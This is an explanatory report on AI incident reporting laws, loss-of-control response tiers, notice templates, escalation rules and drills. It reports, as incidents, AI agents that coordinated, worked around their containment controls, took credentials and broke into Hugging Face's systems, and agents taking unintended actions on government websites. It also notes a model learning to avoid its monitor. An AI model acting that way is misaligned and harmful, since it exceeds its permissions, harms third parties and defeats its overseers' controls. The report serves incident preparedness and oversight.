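Several governments now expect reports of AI incidents, but their rules differ in legal force. The deadlines for the two US states and the EU come from *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

| Rule | Status | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since 1 January 2026 | An imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Authorities |
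| New York's RAISE Act | Law, in force from 1 January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Regulators |
| The same EU code | As above | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Regulators |
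| Demand by the White House's Super Intelligence Force, 9 October 2026 | Presented as mandatory; no known penalty | A security incident involving a company's AI model | None reported | Affected parties |

News accounts disagree about which incidents California's law requires companies to report. Jacobs (2025), in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*, includes autonomous cyberattacks, whereas ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* says that only physical harm counts. ITPro's description is too narrow, because the law also covers some models that deceive their developers, but that doesn't tell us whether a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would qualify. The law's 24-hour deadline almost certainly didn't apply to that break-in, because nobody's life was in danger.

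Under the EU's five-day deadline, a report may have been due by 10 July, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This assumes that the takeover of OpenAI's own server on 5 July counted as a serious breach and that the five days ran from its discovery. But the report would have gone to regulators, who would have had no reason to warn Hugging Face in particular. The EU code may not have applied at all, because the model that did most of the work was an internal prototype.

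Reports help governments see patterns across companies, but the owner of the affected system usually needs a warning more urgently. The White House demand is the only rule in the table that is mainly about telling that owner. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that officials announced the demand on the day Anthropic disclosed the police and government website incidents. The Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI for the president, called reporting a national security duty. UA.News notes that nobody has specified how the government will check compliance or punish a company that stays silent. Until somebody does, companies have less reason to fear breaking this rule than breaking a statute with fines.

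China has a more developed plan for handling incidents. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies that provide AI services, which apply these phases to generative AI and sort incidents into four levels of severity. But Zhang and colleagues consider China's mechanisms for preventing a catastrophe underdeveloped.

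### When a report becomes an emergency

A government can require firms to report incidents without having decided when it will act on the reports. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found "no clear thresholds" for when a loss of control should start an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate risks, and governments had no common way to analyse them.

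The RAND study recommends that governments and developers first agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers should write escalation protocols, practise them regularly, and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible. Governments should consider mandatory reporting and set up protected channels for employees to disclose dangers. The reporting laws of 2025 implement some of these recommendations, but the deadlines above don't commit any government to a particular response.

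Zhang and colleagues (2026) focus on prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They want China to require tests for catastrophic risks and policies in which developers commit to safeguards at set capability thresholds. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes three classes of response for use after control has been lost.

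| Class | If the loss of control is accidental | If an AI system is working against people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, targeted isolation, AI systems used as a countermeasure |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, divided national networks, emergency controls on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
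| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries, separation of infrastructure at borders | Shutdown of power and production, even at catastrophic cost, to prevent something worse |

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. Against a hostile system, people should authorise each step and keep the measures in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

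This choice depends on the cause, which is often unknown at the start. The agents that entered Hugging Face had coordinated without instructions, which resembles Gruetzemacher's accidental category, but they had also worked around the controls meant to contain them. A mistake about the cause matters little in Class 0, where isolation is sensible either way, but in Class 2 it could lead a government to cut off a country's electricity for no reason. Gruetzemacher accepts that the categories can overlap, but leaves detection and verification outside the framework and argues that the response should still work when both are poor. That is reasonable for an automatic switch that is easy to reset, but a false alarm that led to a power shutdown would itself be a disaster.

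Gruetzemacher's proposals for resilience partly address this. If hospitals, food supplies and governments could cope with a shutdown, it would do less harm, and officials would be more willing to order one when needed.

None of the incidents in the first table came near these emergencies. Zhang and colleagues reserve "catastrophe" for events with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and Gruetzemacher's framework covers only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Neither paper provides the threshold that RAND found missing, because one deals mainly with what developers do before an emergency and the other assumes that somebody has already recognised the emergency.

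A government could fill part of the gap with a trigger that doesn't depend on intent or confirmed harm. For instance, it could begin an emergency response when a developer has ordered its agents to stop and can't show within a stated time that they have stopped. The developer's evidence would need careful checking. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the family of models behind the intrusion was shut down, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

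### Warning people before the facts are certain

An early warning lets the recipient change passwords, save records and look for damage. The recipient may also have evidence that the sender lacks. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face about them before knowing whether the two incidents were connected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, which helped both companies see that they might be investigating the same attack.

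The case against early warnings is that some will be wrong. Frequent false warnings teach people to ignore them, and a warning that names the wrong culprit can harm someone who did nothing. Even careful investigators make mistakes. Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and later corrected the length of the attack and its description of the datasets, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. On 30 July it also corrected its account of outside parties, to make clear that the maintainers of the cybersecurity test had played no part in OpenAI's use of it.

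Companies also worry that a notice will be used against them. A non-profit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, though OpenAI says the case has no merit. The EU code tries to reduce this fear by stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the code is voluntary, and this statement may not reassure a company's lawyers about how a court in another country would treat a notice.

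The cost-loss rule helps a firm decide when a warning is worth sending, provided the firm uses the recipient's costs. Suppose a customer would spend $10,000 checking its systems after a warning, and an early warning would avert $100,000 of damage if the incident were real. The warning is worthwhile when the probability of an incident is above 10%. In the earlier example, one alert puts the probability at 4.3%, which is too low, but alerts from two independent monitors raise it to 67%. If the customer is a hospital and an early warning would avert $1 million of damage, the threshold falls to 1%, and one alert is enough. The firm's embarrassment doesn't belong in the calculation, because including it would make the firm warn people too late.

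Often the firm won't need to estimate a probability, because a server record may prove that an agent entered a system outside its work order, even if nobody yet knows why or what damage it did. The firm should tell the system's owner within four hours of receiving such a record, including at weekends. Anthropic found its three incidents on a Friday and sent the notices the following Monday. There is no sign that the wait caused harm, but anyone holding a copied password can use it until the owner changes it.

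The four hours help only if the firm finds the record. Each night, a program should compare the agents' outgoing connections and submitted forms with their work orders, and send any mismatch to the engineer on duty. If that check had caught the Philadelphia tip, the police could have heard about it within two days.

### What the notice should contain

Hugging Face's first notice, on 16 July, is a good example. According to The Record, the company said it had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. It was still assessing whether the attack had affected partners' or customers' data. The notice separated what the company knew from what it was still checking, so later findings could add to it without contradicting it.

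OpenAI's notice of 21 July left more questions unanswered. The Record notes that OpenAI didn't say which data its agents had accessed or how long they had access before anyone detected them. OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report "in the coming weeks" and published it 36 days after the first notice. A company can promise the next update by a specific hour even when it doesn't know when its investigation will end.

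Suppose one of the firm's agents opens an access key to a hospital's patient database that its work order doesn't list. The first notice could look like this.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Notice 1, sent at 15:40 on 3 March |
| What we know | One of our agents opened a key to your patient database at 14:05, according to the key service's log |
| What we don't know | Whether the agent used the key, why it opened it, and whether other agents have a copy |
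| What we have checked | Your server's records from 14:05 to 15:00, which show no use of the key; we have not checked later records |
| What we have done | Removed the agent's write access at 14:09 and restricted the agents that do similar work |
| What you should do now | Replace the key, and keep your database logs |
| Next notice | By 19:00 today, even if we have learned nothing new |
| Contact | The engineer on duty, on a phone line with staff all night |

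The line about checks keeps readers from taking "no evidence" to mean "no harm". A hospital can see that nobody has examined the records after 15:00 and decide to check them itself. The cause stays under "what we don't know" until somebody has evidence of it, so the firm doesn't have to call the event an attack, an accident or the work of a rogue agent.

The firm should send the 19:00 notice on time, because the hospital could take silence to mean the problem is over. If the facts have changed, the new notice should state which earlier sentence was wrong and what replaces it. Quietly editing a web page is a poor substitute, since people who acted on the old version may never see the correction.

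The first contact should be a phone call to a number both sides agreed on in advance. During the July intrusion, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, so they might have been able to read a warning posted there.

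## Declaring, lowering and testing the levels

In the firm's scheme, the engineer on duty declares the level. At two in the morning that engineer may be asleep or on the phone to another customer, so the scheme also has to name who acts instead and how soon.

Saul (2025) manages a team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with security incidents. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, he reports that customers without such a rule improvise containment, which can do more damage than the attacker. He recommends settling in advance what each way of containing a system would cost the business and who has the authority to accept that cost. The firm's managers can accept it when they sign the scheme, for example by agreeing that a fired trigger justifies $20,000 of delayed work, so that nobody has to ask their permission at night.

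A program calls the engineer on duty first, a named deputy after two minutes, and the senior reviewer on shift after four. Whoever answers first has the engineer's full authority and must declare the level within five minutes of the record reaching the monitor. This limit is shorter than the 15 minutes nuclear plants allow because an agent can do serious damage in less time than that.

### One person to raise, two to lower

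Anyone on duty may raise the level alone. If two people each independently detect 90% of incidents, the firm would respond to 99% of incidents when either can raise the level, but only 81% when both must agree.

By the same arithmetic, two people are better than one for lowering the level. If each person would wrongly judge that an incident was over in 10% of cases, one person alone would restore write access too soon in 10% of incidents, but two who had to agree would do so in 1%. The 1% figure holds only if they look at the evidence separately. A tired colleague who first hears "this looks fine" might go along with half of the other person's mistakes, which would raise the figure to 5%. Neither of the two should be responsible for the job that is waiting.

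Lowering a level also requires positive evidence, meaning an observation that would be unlikely if the danger were still there. One example is a server refusing a trial write. An hour without alerts qualifies only if the monitor has just detected a record planted to test it.

A reviewer acting alone on a hunch may raise the level far enough to restrict every agent or stop a single one. Only the engineer or the deputy may stop all 400 agents, because doing so costs $500,000.

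### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

The obvious objection to letting one person raise the alarm is that the alarm may be false, as it was in Hawaii on 13 January 2018. During a drill, an officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a missile warning to the whole state, although the other warning officers knew it was a drill.

The night shift supervisor had started the drill without notice by playing a recording over the phone to the day shift. The recording included the word "exercise" three times, but also "THIS IS NOT A DRILL", which was not in the agency's script. The day supervisor had misunderstood which shift would take part and was not in the room. MPR News (2018) reports that the officer believed a missile was coming and had not picked the wrong menu item by accident. The software then asked the officer to confirm the alert. Such a prompt can catch an accidental selection,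 but it doesn't help when the person wrongly believes the threat is real.

The times below come from the *Preliminary Report* (2018) by the FCC, the US communications regulator, and from *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018) by DHS OIG, the inspector general responsible for FEMA, the federal emergency agency.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | The drill begins |
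| 8:07 | The alert goes out to phones, radio and television |
| 8:09–8:10 | The agency tells the governor, the US Pacific Command and Honolulu police that there is no missile |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert, which stops further copies but tells nobody who already has one |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:26 | The agency calls FEMA for advice and nobody answers |
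| 8:27 | The agency settles on the type of message to use for the correction |
| 8:30 | FEMA confirms that choice |
| 8:31 | A supervisor starts to create the message |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out on the same channels as the alert |

The agency knew within about three minutes that there was no missile, but it took 38 minutes to send a correction: five to cancel the alert, 15 more to choose a type of message, three to hear from FEMA, and 15 to prepare and send the correction. Staff told the inspectors they knew they didn't need FEMA's approval but thought it prudent to ask because the first message had been so serious.

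The FCC found that a lack of preparation was largely responsible for the delay. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, testimony by an FCC official, McGinnis (2018) adds that the drill checklist had no procedure for correcting a false alert. KALW (2018) reports that the state agency held frequent exercises, but repeating that checklist would not have taught staff to send a correction. The agency had also not required a second officer to confirm a missile alert, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

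The regulator recommended that more than one person check the content of any alert that affects a large part of the population. This would have worked in Hawaii, since only one officer was mistaken and the others were on the same call. At the firm, one person should still be able to raise a level and restrict the agents, because removing an agent's write access delays some work and the firm can restore it within minutes. A second person should check any message that asks all customers to act, since an instruction to shut down their servers is much harder to take back.

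Correcting a false message is different from lowering the level. Anyone on duty who knows that a message was wrong should immediately send a correction on every channel that carried the message. The level should stay where it is until two people lower it. The firm can write most of the correction beforehand: "Our message of [time] was wrong. You do not need to [action]." It should also check that its software can send a correction. DHS OIG reports that Monterey Park, California, sent a live alert when it meant to send a test, using software that could not cancel a message.

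### Restarting after a real incident

A false alarm ends when somebody explains it, but after a real incident the firm also has to show that its agents are safe to restart. According to the National Law Review, the practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 cover this stage.

Operators should first rebuild from verified copies of the model, the software that connects it to its tools, and the tools' settings. The newest backup may be unsafe. If an agent planted a script on Monday that reopens its access, restoring Tuesday's backup will restore the script too. Operators should also fix or report any weakness the agent exploited.

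Next, they should check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. The firm should test each one, for example with a staged record that the monitor has to detect and a practice job that the engineer has to stop.

The third step is to verify that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. An agent may not behave the same way twice, so the firm should feed the recorded actions to its controls instead of having an agent repeat the job. It should also test altered versions of the recording, because engineers designed the new controls around that one incident. If the controls catch all 20 of 20 altered versions, they could still miss up to 14% of such cases (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If they catch all 100 of 100, the limit falls to 3%.

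Finally, operators should resume only when their leadership is satisfied with the remaining risk, and should record both that risk and the decision to restart. A useful entry is specific: "The new rule does not cover deletions of fewer than 20 files. The head of operations accepts this until 1 May." Including a name and an end date means that somebody has to review the decision.

The agencies add that recovery from an incident during training should neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect. If a developer simply penalises whatever its monitor catches, the model might learn to avoid the monitor. The firm doesn't train its own models, so it can leave this to its supplier.

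### The complete scheme

The table combines the firm's rules. It assumes two monitors with independent errors, one reading the agents' logs and the other the servers' records. A label can apply to one agent, a group or all 400. Every gap in the data is measured from the last record.

| Label | Trigger | If data are missing | Action | Who declares | Time limit | Step-down rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
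| Normal | None has fired | Shorter gaps than those below change nothing | Agents work with full permissions | Nobody needs to | None | None |
| Watch | Somebody's hunch; or more than 60 questions from agents in 10 minutes | No signal from a monitor for 1 minute, or no logs for 5 | Reviewers read more, and sooner | A program or anyone on duty | At once | To Normal: 24 hours of full data with no open alert; two people agree |
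| Restricted | One alert from either monitor (all agents); or an action that breaches the work order (agents concerned) | No signal or logs for 15 minutes; at once for agents with an open alert or a live conversion under way | Remove write access, then attempt a trial write | A program or anyone on duty | 5 minutes | To Watch: probability of an incident at 0.8% or less, on positive evidence; two people agree |
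| Stopped | Alerts from both monitors; or a trial write that should fail succeeds | Silence alone never leads here; but if one monitor has an open alert and the other is silent for 15 minutes, stop the agents concerned | Put each job in its safe state | Engineer on duty, then deputy, then senior reviewer | 5 minutes to declare, then up to 5 to reach the safe state | To Restricted: records show the alerts were false, and two people agree; after a real incident, all four recovery steps and a senior manager's approval |

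The 24 hours, like most of the other times, are a first guess.

### A night with one alert and little else

The scheme should still give clear instructions when several things fail together, such as when the log service develops a fault and the engineer on duty can't be reached.

| Time | What happens | What the scheme requires |
|---|---|---|
| 01:20 | Logs from 30 agents stop arriving | Nothing yet |
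| 01:25 | The gap reaches 5 minutes | Watch for the 30 agents, data partial |
| 01:35 | The gap reaches 15 minutes | A program removes their write access and calls the engineer, who starts looking for the fault |
| 02:00 | The entries from 01:20, now 40 minutes old, arrive; the log monitor finds suspicious edits in them and raises an alert | A program removes write access from all 400 agents; trial writes fail, as they should |
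| 02:00 | The server monitor shows no alert, but its last signal came at 01:58 | Treat it as missing, so that its silence doesn't count as reassurance |
| 02:04 | Neither the engineer nor the deputy has answered | The senior reviewer takes over |
| 02:13 | The server monitor has been silent for 15 minutes | The reviewer stops the 30 agents |
| 02:30 | Nobody has shown that the alert is false | All levels stay as they are |
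| 02:50 | The server monitor returns and detects a staged record; the servers' records show only edits that the work orders allowed | The reviewer and the deputy, who has called back, check the records separately |
| 03:05 | Both conclude that the alert was false | 370 agents go to Watch; the other 30 go to Restricted until their logs arrive on time |

The decision at 02:13 is the hardest to justify. One alert puts the probability of an incident at 4.3%, far below the 48% needed to stop every agent. The server monitor's silence may raise it a lot. Over 100,000 days, the log monitor produces 1,998 false alerts, and only about two would coincide with an unrelated server monitor outage of more than 15 minutes. If 10% of incidents silence the server monitor, nine of the 90 real alerts would come with a long silence, so the probability would be 9 in 11, or 82%. But a single network fault could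 have both delayed the logs and cut off the server monitor, in which case the silence is weak evidence of an incident and the probability stays near 4.3%.

The reviewer can decide without knowing which explanation is right. Stopping 30 agents costs about $36,000 more than restricting them, if the cost is proportional to their number. If the danger is confined to those agents, stopping them is worthwhile at any probability above 3.6%, and both estimates are higher than that. At 02:00 it was still better to wait, because a working server monitor would normally settle the question within minutes.

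The night cost about $56,000 and was a false alarm, as most such nights will be. The 15-minute wait was also risky, because the 30 agents still had write access between 01:20 and 01:35, and nothing anyone did at 02:00 could have undone any damage from that period.

### Do two people read the scheme alike?

The example assumes that the reviewer read the table as its writers intended. The firm can test this by having two engineers separately label 100 written scenarios. Suppose they agree on 80.

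Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If each engineer labels 66 scenarios Normal, 24 Watch, 8 Restricted and 2 Stopped, but hands the labels out at random, they will still agree on about 50. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement they covered:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

The engineers achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance, which is a kappa of 0.60. With 100 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.76. Kappa depends on which scenarios the firm chose. If each label had applied to 25 scenarios, chance agreement would have been 25%, and the same 80 matches would have given a kappa of 0.73.

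Kappa doesn't show whether the engineers were right. Both might take silence from a failed monitor as a good sign and agree perfectly, so the firm also has to compare their answers with those of the people who wrote the scheme. This version of kappa also treats small and dangerous disagreements the same. The 20 disagreements might look like this.

| The two labels chosen | Scenarios | Does the choice affect write access? |
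|---|---|---|
| Normal and Watch | 11 | No |
| Normal and Restricted | 3 | Yes |
| Watch and Restricted | 2 | Yes |
| Stopped and either Normal or Watch | 3 | Yes |
| Stopped and Restricted | 1 | No, but restricted agents can still read customers' data |

The firm should start with the eight scenarios in which one engineer would have let the agents keep write access and the other would have removed it, then turn to the four in which one of them chose Stopped. Stopped is the most expensive action, and each engineer chose it twice but never for the same scenario. A kappa of 0.6 does not show this disagreement.

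The cause is often ambiguous wording. "Restrict after 15 minutes without logs" could mean 15 minutes after the last record or 15 minutes after the gap passed its five-minute limit. The firm should rewrite the rule, then test it with new scenarios and different engineers, because the first two engineers will remember how their disagreement was resolved.

### What drills reveal and miss

Labelling scenarios at a desk doesn't test how people decide when they have little time or can't reach a colleague. A tabletop exercise is somewhat closer to a real incident, because a group talks through an imagined one and has to decide together. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes 60-minute role-plays about failures of fictional AI systems. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while people are using it to assess a video with grave geopolitical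 consequences.

Government agencies have held larger exercises. More than 50 AI experts took part in CISA's first AI exercise, according to SecurityWeek. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes the second exercise, which tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Testing a draft is a good use of a tabletop exercise because participants can still change the text.

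Tabletop exercises are good at exposing gaps in authority. The FedScoop commentary *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* gives the example of an analyst who detects a misused account but doesn't know who can approve disabling it. It recommends that participants define success beforehand, because one team may be satisfied with an alert while another expects containment. They should also record how long each decision took and make someone responsible for correcting each fault.

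But a tabletop exercise usually starts when the organiser announces an alert, so nobody learns whether the monitor would have raised one. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two live tests in which CISA staff played the attackers. At the first organisation, they took over several workstations and moved on to other systems, and the security team never flagged them. At the second, the security team caught and isolated the first attempt. Two organisations that asked for a test can't represent the rest, but a tabletop exercise might have made them look equally well prepared.

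Conversation is also slow, and participants in NIST's workshop warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk. The firm therefore has to test its automatic steps on running agents. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, in which the organisation tells agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access and stopped acting. The agents should be working as a group during the drill. Testing one agent at a time could not have shown what happened in July 2026, when about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately joined the attack on Hugging Face.

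| Exercise | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Written scenarios | Wording that people read differently | Time pressure and missing people |
| Tabletop | Gaps in authority and in contacts outside the firm | Whether monitors detect anything, and how fast |
| Stand-down drill | Agents that keep their access after a stop | Whether anyone would have ordered the stop |
| Unannounced live test | Failed detection and unanswered calls | Kinds of incident that nobody thought to stage |

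Only an unannounced test can show how often the engineer on duty answers at two in the morning. It is also the riskiest kind of test, since Hawaii's alert began as a drill without notice. The regulator advised testing in a closed environment and keeping live and test software clearly apart. The firm should disconnect the system that sends messages to customers, and put someone in the room who knows about the test and has the power to end it. As in the firm's staged tests, that person has a list of the planned alerts, and any other alert ends the exercise at once. Otherwise the exercise should continue past the alarm until the staff have written a correction and two people have agreed to lower the level.
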